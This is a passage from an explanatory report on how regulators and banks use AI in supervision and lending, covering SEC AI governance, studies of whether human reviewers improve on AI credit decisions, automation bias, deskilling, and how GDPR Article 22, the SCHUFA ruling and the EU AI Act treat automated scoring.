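The principle is sound but easy to satisfy. If ATLAS flags Dana and investigators find that she called her cousin at the company that week, the flag is no longer the only evidence. But people often call their cousins, so the call may barely change the chance that she is guilty. The "sole basis" principle excludes cases based only on a score, but it doesn't specify how much the other evidence must add.

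Atkins also said that human interaction is imperative at every stage of the SEC's risk assessment program, which includes the choice of whom to examine as well as the decision to charge. But he didn't define interaction, and the term covers both an examiner who reads the filings behind each score and one who simply works down the list.

The statement also doesn't prevent the SEC from leaving a firm alone solely because of a low score. In the example, no one has to sign a decision to leave a firm unexamined for any of the 9,425 unflagged firms. *Government by Algorithm* notes that US law protects agencies' discretion over enforcement because no agency can pursue every violation. If the SEC never examined an adviser, the adviser's clients will rarely be able to find out whether the ranking was at fault.

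Regulators may demand information from a firm after flagging it and before deciding whether to charge it. Morgan and Zaccaro (2026), former SEC trial lawyers who now run an advocacy group, discuss these demands in *AI Is Reshaping Advisor Exams*. Morgan warns of "investigative slop", meaning sloppy subpoenas and inquiries that AI makes easy to produce. He offers a prediction and no documented cases, but the incentive is plausible. If each of the 495 innocent firms in the example spends 60 hours answering a letter, together they spend almost 30,000 hours, even if the SEC drafted each letter in minutes. In the older ARTEMIS process, an examiner reviewed the preliminary results before staff asked brokers for data, partly to avoid burdening them without good reason, and that check becomes more important when letters are easy to write.

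### The SEC's rules for its own AI

The SEC created its AI Task Force in August 2025. The SEC says the task force's duties include coordinating projects across the agency, removing barriers to AI use and maintaining governance. Valerie Szczepanik, the chief AI officer, previously ran the agency's financial technology hub and had earlier worked in its enforcement division (SEC, 2025). She is responsible for both promoting AI and governing it. This can work, but she will sometimes have to delay projects she is supposed to speed up.

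Szczepanik (2025), in *OMB Memorandum M-25-21 Compliance Plan*, set out how the agency would follow the federal rules on AI. Much of the plan from September 2025 concerns procedures that the SEC had yet to build:

| Subject | In place in September 2025 | Still planned or in progress |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | A chief AI officer and a governance group from several offices | Deciding who carries out and oversees the minimum safeguards |
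| Guidance for staff | Guidance and training on particular aspects of AI use | A risk framework for the whole agency, including generative AI |
| Inventory | A standard template for reporting uses | Annual confirmation by each division that its list is complete |
| "High-impact" uses, which need extra safeguards under federal rules | Questions in the template to identify them | Criteria for governing them and a process for checking the safeguards |
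| Withdrawing AI that breaks the rules | General procedures for retiring software | A review of whether those procedures suit AI |

The SEC may have completed some of this since, but its progress in the preceding year had been modest. In September 2024, Bottom (2024) wrote in *SEC AI Compliance Plan* that the agency planned to set up a working group to review its policies. A year later, a governance group existed but had not yet done the review. *The SEC Can and Should Use AI to Create a Fairer Market* (2026), an opinion piece in The Hill, complains that the SEC's draft strategic plan for 2026–2030 gives AI surprisingly little attention.

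According to the compliance plan, the SEC may not have access to the code, models or model weights behind many of its AI products, because it buys them as commercial services and the contractors typically own the intellectual property. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its output. With an older tool such as the Form ADV predictor, staff can at least get a rough idea of which features raised a firm's priority.

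Staff can still test a commercial model without its weights. They could give it 200 old filings, half from advisers later found to have broken the rules, and count how many of those it ranks highly. They could also change one fact in a filing and see whether its ranking moves. But if the vendor updates the model in June, the results from March may no longer apply, and two identical advisers could get different rankings because staff ran their filings in different months. The SEC would notice this only if it knew about the update and repeated the test.

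## Do people decide better with AI preparation, and do they catch its mistakes?

Suppose an AI system proposes the right decision on 90 of 100 loan applications. A loan officer reviews them all, corrects five of the ten errors and overturns four correct proposals. That leaves 91 correct decisions, one more than the AI alone would have made. If she had overturned six correct proposals, there would have been 89, one fewer than with the AI alone, and the bank would still have paid for the review.

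### What an override has to achieve

In a yes-or-no decision, every override either fixes an error or creates one, so review raises accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right. Let a be the share of the AI's proposals that are right, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and d the share of its right proposals that she overturns. The accuracy of the two together is

a + c × (1 − a) − d × a

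The officer corrects half of the errors and overturns 4 of the 90 right proposals, or about 4.4%. Here is how she would do if she reviewed a weaker or a stronger system in the same way:

| AI alone, right out of 100 | Errors she corrects | Right proposals she overturns | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 15 | 3.1 | 81.9 |
| 90 | 5 | 4 | 91 |
| 97 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 94.2 |

Once the AI is right more than about 92% of the time, the reviewer introduces more errors than she corrects, even though her skill hasn't changed. With the strongest system, a colleague who approved everything without reading it would score 97% and look like the better reviewer.

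Accuracy also treats all errors as equally bad. With the margin and loss from Anna's car loan, a good loan of €10,000 earns the bank €300 and a default costs it €4,500. Suppose the officer's five corrections all approve good borrowers whom the AI had refused, and her four mistakes all approve borrowers whom it had refused and who later default. The good loans earn €1,500 and the defaults cost €18,000, so the bank ends up €16,500 worse off even though accuracy rises by one point. Conversely, an officer who refuses ten good borrowers to prevent one default lowers accuracy but leaves the bank €1,500 better off, while ten people who would have repaid don't get loans.

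Whether an officer and an AI do well together also depends on what they are compared with. If the officer alone would get 80 cases right, the AI alone 90 and the two together 87, the pair does better than the officer but worse than the AI. *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) summarises three tests that the computer scientist Ben Green and colleagues proposed for people who use algorithms. People should predict more accurately than they would without the algorithm, judge its accuracy and their own correctly, and not treat groups differently in how they use it. The pair in this example passes the first test, even though the bank would get more cases right by using the AI alone.

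### Lenders who could change the model's answer

At least in car lending, an algorithm can outperform people working without AI. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which an algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% lower default rates than those of human underwriters. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did worse on risky and complex ones, which banks most often reserve for people. Part of the gap probably reflects incentives, since the underwriters had reason to offer overly cheap loans to win business.

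*Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020) tested what happens when people can adjust a model's recommendations. The experiment took place at Credit2B, which scores businesses for suppliers that sell to them on credit. Its neural network gives each customer a score and recommends a credit limit. The researchers randomly gave about half of 428 suppliers a slider to raise or lower that limit, and told them to use it if they had information about the customer that the model lacked. The others saw only the recommendation.

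According to the paper's earlier draft, *Machine + Man* (2019), the suppliers who got the slider increased their departures from the model by 18% more than the control group. Over the next two months, their customers' payment defaults fell by 13% more. These suppliers made many small cuts and a few large increases, so they seem to have been better at spotting customers whom the model underrated. The improvement came from private firms without social media accounts, about which the model had little data. The suppliers' judgement made no measurable difference for listed companies or for private firms on social media.

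This is good evidence that people improve decisions when they have information about a customer that the model lacks. It is weaker evidence about bank loans, because the draft counted a payment up to 30 days late as a default, which is much less serious than never paying. Suppliers in the control group could also depart from the recommendation to some extent, so the experiment compares more discretion with less and does not test the model alone. The model also dates from 2017, and a current one could use more data about small firms, so suppliers would have extra information about fewer customers.

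Suppliers with the slider did worse on payments from customers whom several suppliers were competing for, but their total orders grew by 68% more than those of the control group. They may have knowingly accepted slower payment in return for sales, which would count as a mistake under a model trained only to predict late payment. If so, the suppliers had a different goal from the one the model was trained for, and counting right and wrong overrides can't show which goal was better. The exact figure is somewhat doubtful, because 68% is surprisingly large for two months and the order data rely partly on customers' own projections. One of the three researchers sat on Credit2B's advisory board, as the draft discloses.

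In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied 18,490 ordinary business loans that 24 officers at a Chinese lender approved in 2024. An AI model proposed an amount, an interest rate and a term, or a refusal. An officer then talked to the applicant online for about half an hour and made the decision. The researchers compared the profit on each loan with an estimate of what the AI's terms would have earned. The officers' loans made 13,153 yuan on average, about 9% more than the 12,109 yuan estimated for the AI's terms. However, the officers' changes reduced the profit in about 43% of cases.

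The officers earned more mainly because they lent more. Their average credit limit was 27% higher than the AI's, and they charged lower interest over longer terms. The estimate assumes that a borrower would have been just as likely to default on the AI's smaller loan. An error in that assumption matters little at this lender, which generally gets at least its principal back because it can press a borrower's relatives and business partners for payment and China doesn't allow personal bankruptcy. At a bank that loses 45% of the loan when a borrower defaults, lending 27% more on easier terms could eliminate the gain.

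Chen and colleagues also found that officers added more profit when their notes recorded information the model was unlikely to have, such as whether the borrower's family would step in or why the firm was in a lawsuit. Officers added less when they shared a home town with the borrower or had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and during the busiest hours of the day and around public holidays. These effects were modest. The largest, for behaviour such as asking for data that the AI had already processed, was about 24% of the typical variation between loans.

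In July 2024 the lender began to judge officers explicitly by the quality of their loans as well as the number. Officers then made better use of what they learned from applicants. Favouritism and sales pressure did less damage, but tiredness and distrust of the AI did more. An officer whose pay depends on how many of her loans default may feel that she has to intervene in every file, including those that the AI got right.

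### Which disagreements help?

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which people and an algorithm evaluated loan applications together. The researchers varied how much information the evaluators had and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, but the size of the improvement differed across the four conditions. Evaluators correctly disagreed with the algorithm mainly when it contradicted itself, as a system would if it proposed a refusal but listed mostly favourable facts about the applicant.

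In an interview, Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu said that showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons hardly changed how often they disagreed with it, but they chose better when to disagree. In the formula above, c rose without d rising much. Most of the gain came from refusing fewer good borrowers, with no significant increase in bad approvals. Decisions got worse when evaluators disagreed too often.

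Lu and Zhang reached a similar result with an Asian microlender in *1 + 1 > 2?*. Evaluators decided best when they had both plenty of information and the machine's explanations, and their gender bias also fell. A likely reason is that reviewers can check an explanation against the file only when the file contains enough information.

Explanations don't always help, though. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment by Bauer in which people adjusted too far towards the AI's predictions, especially when the predictions came with explanations. The two findings are compatible, because an explanation that contradicts the file exposes an error, while a plausible one can make an error more convincing. An LLM can write a plausible explanation for nearly anything, so results from scoring models that list a few weighted factors may not apply to LLMs.

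### Advisers and stock analysts

Yang and colleagues ran their own experiment at one of Germany's largest savings banks. A machine-learning model produced advice on whether to invest in personal loans, and bankers could change it before it went out. The bankers changed the advice considerably, but its average quality stayed about the same, so their good and bad overrides roughly cancelled out.

The researchers then invited customers at the branch to invest, and randomly showed each of them either the AI's advice or the advice the bankers had finalised. Customers followed the advice more closely when a banker had taken part, particularly for riskier loans, and ended up better off as a result. Some customers saw the bankers' version labelled as purely human advice, and they followed it about as closely. They apparently didn't expect a banker and an AI together to be more accurate than a banker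 alone. A follow-up online experiment suggests they felt more comfortable with a person involved.

That comfort is useful when the advice is good. But a banker's name would also have made Ruth more comfortable with the advice to put 80% of her savings into shares three years before she needed them. A human reviewer can make an error more harmful without adding to it, because the client is more likely to act on the advice. The stakes in the experiment were also low. According to efl insights (2022), which describes what appears to be the same one, customers invested €100 of the researchers' money in each loan. People may well respond differently to advice when the money is their own.

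*From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compared the forecasts of human stock analysts with those of an AI analyst built for the study. Nobody reviewed any of the forecasts. People did better where knowledge of an institution matters, for example with companies that are in financial distress or have many intangible assets, such as patents and brands. The AI did better when there was a lot of public information. The researchers then gave the AI the human forecasts as an extra input. This combined model beat 57.8% of the analysts' forecasts and, in most years, the AI alone, according to IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023). It also made considerably fewer extreme errors.

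A score of 50% would have been a tie, so 57.8% is a clear advantage but not an overwhelming one. The analysts made their forecasts without seeing this AI's number, and software then set the weight given to their forecasts. If an analyst's estimate is 10 cents too high and the AI's is 6 cents too low, averaging them leaves an error of only 2 cents. An analyst who sees the AI's number first may move towards it, in which case averaging removes less of the error. The study therefore supports combining human and machine judgement, but it doesn't show how a bank's analysts would use an AI forecast they had already seen.

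The systems in these lending and forecasting studies were mostly conventional prediction models. For LLMs, Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Bertomeu and co-authors used Italy's one-month ban on ChatGPT as a natural experiment. Bertomeu and co-authors found that financial analysts had made LLMs part of their work, and that this affected their forecasts. This suggests that the analysts depended on the tool, but it doesn't establish whether an LLM's draft would help a credit committee or a bank supervisor, because a forecast, unlike such a draft, is a single number that can soon be compared with the actual result.

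### Do reviewers correct a biased system?

Human review is often meant to protect people from discrimination by AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) studied 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany to test whether it does. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published their report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*. Their conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes the design.

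First, 528 people from the two countries played the part of applicants. As borrowers, they received 100 units of play money, which a project turned into 300, and they could return any amount to the lender. The researchers trained AI systems on the results. The "generic" version used gender and nationality among other facts, while the "fair" version left both out. The professionals then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, with the generic AI, the fair AI or no AI. The bankers' pay depended on how much an applicant they had chosen repaid.

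The generic AI strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans, and it shifted the professionals' choices against women and Italians. The researchers told its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but they followed its advice as often as others followed the fair AI's. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality. German professionals tended to prefer German applicants and Italians Italian ones, and these preferences affected their choices just as much with an AI as without one.

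A human reviewer can bias lending decisions even when the AI is fair. Suppose 100 men and 100 women are equally able to repay, and a fair system approves 60 of each. A loan officer then reviews the refusals and approves eight men and two women, because the men seemed more confident to her on the phone. The approval rates are now 68% for men and 62% for women. An audit of the AI would find nothing wrong, and each of the ten reversals has a plausible reason on file. All ten borrowers may even repay. The harm falls on the women who were just as creditworthy as the men she approved, but whose refusals she did not overturn.

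Overrides that lean in one direction for one group have also appeared in criminal justice. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) reports that in an online experiment by Green and Chen, participants were more likely to raise the algorithm's risk estimate for Black defendants. These participants were paid to judge defendants online, so the size of the effect tells us little about loan officers. At the microlender Lu and Zhang studied, by contrast, gender bias fell when evaluators had good information and explanations.

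Automation bias may explain the Joint Research Centre's result, but some reviewers may instead have noticed the discrimination and accepted it. In the researchers' tests, the generic AI for lending was correct about 92% of the time and the fair one about 85%, though both figures may be too high because the tests reused the data on which the researchers had built the systems. Still, a banker who wanted to be repaid had some reason to follow the discriminatory advice. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said that in a conflict they would generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Training reviewers to pay closer attention would not stop them from knowingly accepting discriminatory advice.

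The setting also differs from real lending. The bankers earned €4.40 on average, and nobody could complain about their choices or sue them. A real loan officer has more reason to avoid discriminating, but also has more files, less time for each and often no warning about the system. I am not confident about which way these differences would change the result.

Clearer evidence of inattention comes from a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua, cited by Yang and colleagues, in which recruiters screened applications less well because they trusted a high-quality AI too much. But Yang and colleagues also cite studies in which doctors, judges and supply-chain workers gave AI advice too little weight. After Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing, only some of its judges appeared to use them. People can evidently trust AI too much or too little, sometimes within the same profession. If a bank's officers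 already overturn too many good proposals, the bank could make things worse by assuming they trust the software too much and urging them to disagree more.

### When the AI writes the summary

Australia's securities regulator, ASIC, compared AI summaries with human ones in a trial that Amazon's cloud business ran between 15 January and 16 February 2024. According to an ASIC statement quoted by interest.co.nz, an LLM summarised public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. Ten ASIC employees of varying seniority received the same task with similar instructions. Reviewers who didn't know AI was involved then scored the summaries.

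The human summaries got 81% of the available points and the AI's got 47%, according to Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*. iStart's *GenAI summarising may lead to more work* reports that the AI scored 10 out of 15 for coherence and the employees 12. For identifying recommendations on conflicts of interest, the AI scored 5 and the employees 8. The AI did particularly badly at finding references to ASIC in a long document. Its summaries read almost as well as the human ones but contained less of what ASIC wanted to know, so a supervisor who judged them by how well they were written would have trusted them too much.

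These scores describe one model, set up in about a month, and ASIC expected later models to do better, as Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* reports. LLMs have improved so much since early 2024 that the 47% is useless as an estimate of what a supervisor would get today. ASIC could get a new estimate at very little cost by giving the same submissions to a current model and having reviewers score its summaries blind. The human score of 8 out of 15 would still be a useful comparison, because it shows that experienced staff also miss about half of what matters on a hard question.

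Even a good result in a test like ASIC's would not show that people decide better, because ASIC compared summaries and not the decisions people make after reading them. Mediocre summaries could improve decisions about documents that nobody would otherwise read, while excellent ones could make decisions worse if staff stopped opening documents they used to read in full. Errors also become harder to catch as better models make them rarer. If one summary in two omits something important, readers soon learn to check. If one in 200 does, a supervisor who reads two each working day will encounter an omission about once every five months, and will probably have stopped checking by then.

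### Do people lose the skill to disagree?

Deskilling would reduce the share of errors that reviewers catch. If the loan officer from the opening example corrected only three of the AI's ten errors instead of five, and still overturned four right proposals, the pair's score would drop from 91 to 89, below the AI's score of 90 on its own. The ECB worries about deskilling among its own staff, but none of the experiments described here measured it. Costello and colleagues followed payments for two months, and the Joint Research Centre's participants made 12 choices each.

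The Chinese lender in Chen and colleagues' study comes closer, though by accident. Its officers made the decisions until 2020, and the AI made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Then regulators capped interest rates, so the AI could no longer offset high risk by charging more, and tougher competition pushed the company towards smaller firms that data describe poorly. To bring back human judgement, it hired experienced officers from other financial institutions. A lender can do this as long as other institutions are still training people. If most of them automate the same work, there may be few experienced officers left to hire, and this lender's favourable results won't show how a generation trained on AI recommendations would perform.

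Evidence from other fields that people read as deskilling often shows only reduced effort. A recruiter who stops reading carefully because the AI is usually right may read as well as ever once it is gone. To distinguish lost skill from reduced effort, a bank would have to test people without the AI, before and after they have worked with it. Suppose a credit analyst finds 80 of 100 problems that the bank has planted in old files, and 90 with AI. Two years later, she takes a fresh test without it. Finding 80 again would show no loss of skill, while finding 65 would show a loss, provided that colleagues who never used the AI still find about 80. Many banks have already introduced their tools, so they can no longer run the first test.

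Italy's ChatGPT ban doesn't settle the question either, because an analyst who loses a tool overnight will probably do worse for a while simply from losing the help, just as an accountant would without a spreadsheet. Some evidence also points the other way. Yang and colleagues cite 2023 work by Abdel-Karim and co-authors in which people who worked closely with an AI reflected more on their own reasoning and learned from it, so an experienced analyst who questions a system's output every day might improve.

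Junior staff may be the more serious case. They have no skill to lose yet, so a test before and after would not show a decline. But they might miss the practice their older colleagues learned from, such as reading a few hundred loan files from beginning to end. This is an inference, but a bank could check it by comparing new analysts who work without AI summaries for their first year with new analysts who use them from the start.

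### When nobody knows the right answer

All of this assumes that someone can eventually tell which decisions were right. Lenders can find this out only for the loans they made. *Better together* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2025) reports that Lu and Zhang's microlending experiments judged decisions by default rates, so they share this limitation. In Chen and colleagues' study, privacy rules barred the lender from even keeping information on the applications it rejected.

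Chen and colleagues argue that this hardly affects their result. Officers rarely refused a loan that the AI had approved, so in nearly all the missing cases the officer and the AI agreed, and the officer added nothing. This is a fair answer to what officers add to the AI, but it doesn't show how many good borrowers the officer and the AI both turned away.

The missing outcomes also make it hard to interpret a successful override. Suppose an officer approves 40 people whom the AI had refused, and 38 of them repay. She looks very skilled. But that depends on how many of the other refused applicants would have repaid, which the bank doesn't know. It could find out by lending €10,000 each to 100 refused applicants chosen at random:

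| Share of refused applicants who would repay | What the officer's 38 out of 40 means | The bank's result on 100 random loans |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | She chose no better than chance, and the AI is too strict | A gain of €6,000 |
| 70% | She is much better than chance at finding good borrowers | A loss of €114,000 |

With loans of €500, the bank in this example would lose at most €5,700, so a microlender can afford the experiment much more easily than a bank that makes large business loans. That may be one reason several of the best field experiments come from small, short-term lending.

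Bank supervisors can't find out whether AI preparation improves their decisions, however much they spend. Suppose a supervisory team with AI preparation tells a bank to hold €200 million of extra capital, where the same team without AI would have asked for €100 million. If the bank is healthy five years later, the extra capital may have saved it, or it may have been unnecessary and left customers with fewer loans. If the bank fails, €200 million may still have been a sensible amount given what anyone could have known at the time. With about 110 large banks and few failures, a real difference between deciding with and without AI could take decades to appear.

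Researchers can use substitute measures, but each is narrower. They could ask a panel of experienced supervisors to grade the decisions, although a panel that shares the team's blind spots will approve its mistakes. They could also remove a known fact from an AI summary and see who notices. This would measure error-catching quite well, but it would not show how much capital the bank should hold once the missing fact is found, because good supervisors disagree about that even after reading the same file.

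## When does the law treat AI output as the decision itself?

When a bank refuses Anna's car loan, an officer's name is usually on the file, even if the officer only passed on a score. Whether the refusal is legally a human decision or an automated one depends on how much the score influenced it, and legal systems measure this differently. Under EU data protection law, the test is whether the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The EU's AI Act exempts some tools from its stricter duties if they do not "materially" influence the outcome. US federal agencies need extra safeguards when AI output is "a principal basis" for their decisions.

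### The score that was already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A lender may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the applicant can at least ask for a human to intervene, give her view and contest the result. If "solely" is read literally, a lender could avoid these rules by having someone sign each refusal.

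The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a similar problem in 2023. A German lender had refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit information agency. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her credit score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, so she went to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether the score itself could be an automated decision.

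In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision where the lender draws strongly on it. Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it affects the person legally or in a similarly significant way. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced that probability automatically. As for the effect, the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases".

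This puts the decision earlier in the chain, when SCHUFA calculated the score with no person involved. The judges used the bank's behaviour only to establish how much the score mattered. If they had treated the bank's refusal as the decision, they would have had to ask what the bank's employee contributed.

The CJEU also reasoned that treating the score as only "a preparatory act" would, in practice, leave the applicant without an explanation. SCHUFA wouldn't have to give her one, because it had decided nothing. The bank might have to but generally couldn't, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA arrives at its scores.

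Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies, even if the applicant has not objected. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German provision on scoring was a valid authorisation, which that court seriously doubted. The judgment did not ban credit scores, and a score does not count as a decision if the lender gives it modest weight.

### How strongly is "strongly"?

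A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the result depends on a factual finding about how lenders use the score. The same score could therefore be an automated decision at a bank that follows it, but not at a bank that treats it as one of ten factors. The agency may not know how each of its customers uses the score.

A high refusal rate among low-scoring applicants does not by itself show that the score decides the outcome. Suppose 200 of a bank's applicants score below its limit and officers refuse 190 of them. The officers may be following the score, or they may be reading each file and judging most of these applicants too risky. The bank could test this by giving officers the same 200 files without the scores. If they still refuse 180, the score changes little, but if they refuse only 90, it accounts for about half of the refusals.

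A bank could also lower its refusal rate at little cost. With the 3% margin and 45% loss from Anna's case, a €10,000 loan to someone with a 7% risk of default loses the bank €36 on average. Approving 30 more people at that level of risk, without opening their files, would cut the bank's refusal rate from 95% to 80% at an expected cost of €1,080. A court that looked only at the refusal rate might then conclude that the officers use their own judgement.

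The law is less clear when a bank calculates the score itself. The gap in protection that worried the CJEU is smaller, since the same firm holds the model and makes the decision. The broad reading of "decision" could cover an in-house score too, but the judges ruled only on scores from credit agencies, so a bank can argue that the officer's decision is the only one. For the bank with a referral band from 4% to 9%, this uncertainty affects the 200 applicants whom an officer sees. The 150 whom the system refuses by itself fall under Article 22 on any reading.

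### What the applicant can find out

The right to contest a refusal is of little use to someone who doesn't know the reason for it. In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score, showed very good credit standing and so apparently did not describe the calculation that had led to the refusal.

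The Austrian court's appointed expert thought that CK should receive her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the intervals within which different data get the same value. In the expert's view, Dun & Bradstreet would also have had to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check this information.

The CJEU confirmed that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of automated decisions about them. The firm must explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles that it actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

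Anna's explanation could then be short. The bank might tell her that the model put her risk of default at 7%, above the limit of 6.25%, and that without her other loan it would have been 5.5%. She would see immediately that the bank was still counting a loan she had paid off last year, which a printout of several hundred decision trees would not have helped her notice.

But the bank chooses which difference to mention. It could just as truthfully tell Anna that she would have passed with €400 more income a month, and she might never learn about the error. This is why it matters that the bank must also explain which of her data it used and how.

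A firm can no longer refuse all explanation by citing trade secrets. To protect them, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. National law can't set a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is involved.

In both cases, the duty to explain applies to automated decisions. If an officer really made the decision, the applicant's right to learn the logic behind the score is much less certain, so a lender that would rather not explain its model has a reason to put an officer between the score and the decision.

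### Will Article 22 change?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The proposed Article 22 would have let a firm rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision, which would have made fully automated lending easier to justify.

National governments seem to have dropped this idea. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found that an early compromise text in the Council, where the governments negotiate, had removed the changes to Article 22. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, a summary by the Society for Computers & Law, does not mention Article 22 in its account of the Council's GDPR amendments. This suggests that the changes stayed out, although the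 summary could have omitted them.

Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that negotiations can start only after the European Parliament adopts a position, which it has not yet done. The proposal has drawn more than 1,000 amendments in Parliament, so the Commission's idea could return. For now, Article 22 applies unchanged.

### "Preparatory task" under the AI Act

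The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies systems mainly by their intended purpose. Systems meant to "evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score" are high-risk, the category with the strictest duties short of a ban, unless they are used to detect fraud. The system that scores Anna is therefore high-risk even at a bank where officers read every file in full. Under amendments that the EU adopted in June 2026, the duties for such systems start on 2 December 2027.

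Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". One way to qualify is to "perform a preparatory task to an assessment". The Act's preamble gives modest examples of such tasks, such as indexing, searching, linking data and translating documents, and assumes that tools of this kind have very little impact on the assessment that follows. Without the preamble, the phrase could exempt almost everything software does before a person signs.

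The Act's exemption does not cover listed systems that profile people, which are always high-risk. As in the GDPR, profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as their economic situation, reliability or behaviour. Credit scoring does this, so a bank cannot exempt it as preparatory. EU law therefore does not treat credit scores as mere preparation, under Article 22 because of how lenders use them and under the AI Act because they evaluate a person.

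The results for other tools are less obvious:

| System | Automated decision under data protection law? | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| A credit agency's score for Anna's loan | Yes, if the bank draws strongly on it | Yes |
| An LLM that finds and translates Anna's documents | Hardly | Probably not, as a preparatory task |
| An LLM that drafts a memo assessing Anna | Only if the officer largely follows it | Probably, because it evaluates her |
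| The same LLM for the wholesaler's €2 million loan | No, because the borrower is a company | No, for the same reason |
| Heimdall's translation of Jorge's questionnaire | No | No |
| Heimdall's flags on Jorge's answers | Probably not | Probably not, because banking supervision is not a listed use |

A single sentence in a memo can determine whether the LLM that drafted it qualifies for the exemption. "Her payslips show €2,900 a month" reports a fact, while "Her income is stable and she should manage the repayments" evaluates her economic situation. A bank that wants the exemption could instruct the LLM to list only facts, but it would have to check that the drafts comply. A firm that claims the exemption must document its reasons before it puts the system on the market or into use. A bank that turns a general-purpose LLM into a tool for assessing borrowers may take on the duties of a developer.

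The preamble's assumption about impact is doubtful for search tools. In the wholesaler's case, the software wasn't evaluating anyone when it failed to retrieve page 212, but the omission made a losing loan look profitable. That influenced the outcome about as materially as a wrong score would have. The Act's credit category doesn't cover the case anyway, because it protects individuals, not companies. Both EU tests therefore largely exclude the loans for which banks are most likely to commission long memos.

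### Are supervisors' own tools covered?

Supervisors' AI tools mostly fall outside the AI Act's high-risk duties. The Act applies to public authorities and EU institutions, including the ECB, but the high-risk duties apply only to listed uses, and banking supervision is not listed. Tools such as Agora, Navi and Medusa mostly process information about banks. The list includes some law enforcement uses, but these concern criminal offences, and the preamble excludes the administrative work of financial intelligence units, which analyse reports of suspicious payments.

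Heimdall is the most debatable case because it deals with people. The Act lists systems for recruitment or selection, including those that evaluate candidates. This category probably doesn't cover Heimdall, because the bank has already selected Jorge and the ECB is checking whether he meets a legal standard, although its decision can keep him out of the job. If a court decided that the category did apply, the translations would still count as preparatory. The flags would be much harder to defend, since comparing a candidate's answers with criteria for reputation and conflicts of interest looks a lot like profiling.

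Data protection law applies more broadly. A separate regulation for EU institutions contains a rule that closely matches Article 22 of the GDPR, and the Society for Computers & Law reports that the Council wants to keep that regulation in line with any changes to the GDPR. Under the SCHUFA reasoning, the rule's application would depend on whether the ECB's experts draw strongly on Heimdall. A Heimdall flag normally leads to a question for the candidate, not a refusal, so it doesn't come close to deciding the case.

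A missing flag may come closer to being the decision itself, because experts who read only the highlighted passages would approve Jorge. But he has no reason to complain about that, and the bank's depositors, who might suffer if he is unsuitable, can't invoke his rights. The same applies to a money-laundering alert that software closes. These rules protect people against wrong refusals but do very little about wrong approvals, although the omissions that are hardest to notice often lead to them.

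### What oversight does the Act require?

For high-risk systems, the Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the developer and the user. Under Article 14, the developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. The overseers must also be able to stay aware of the danger of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", known as automation bias.

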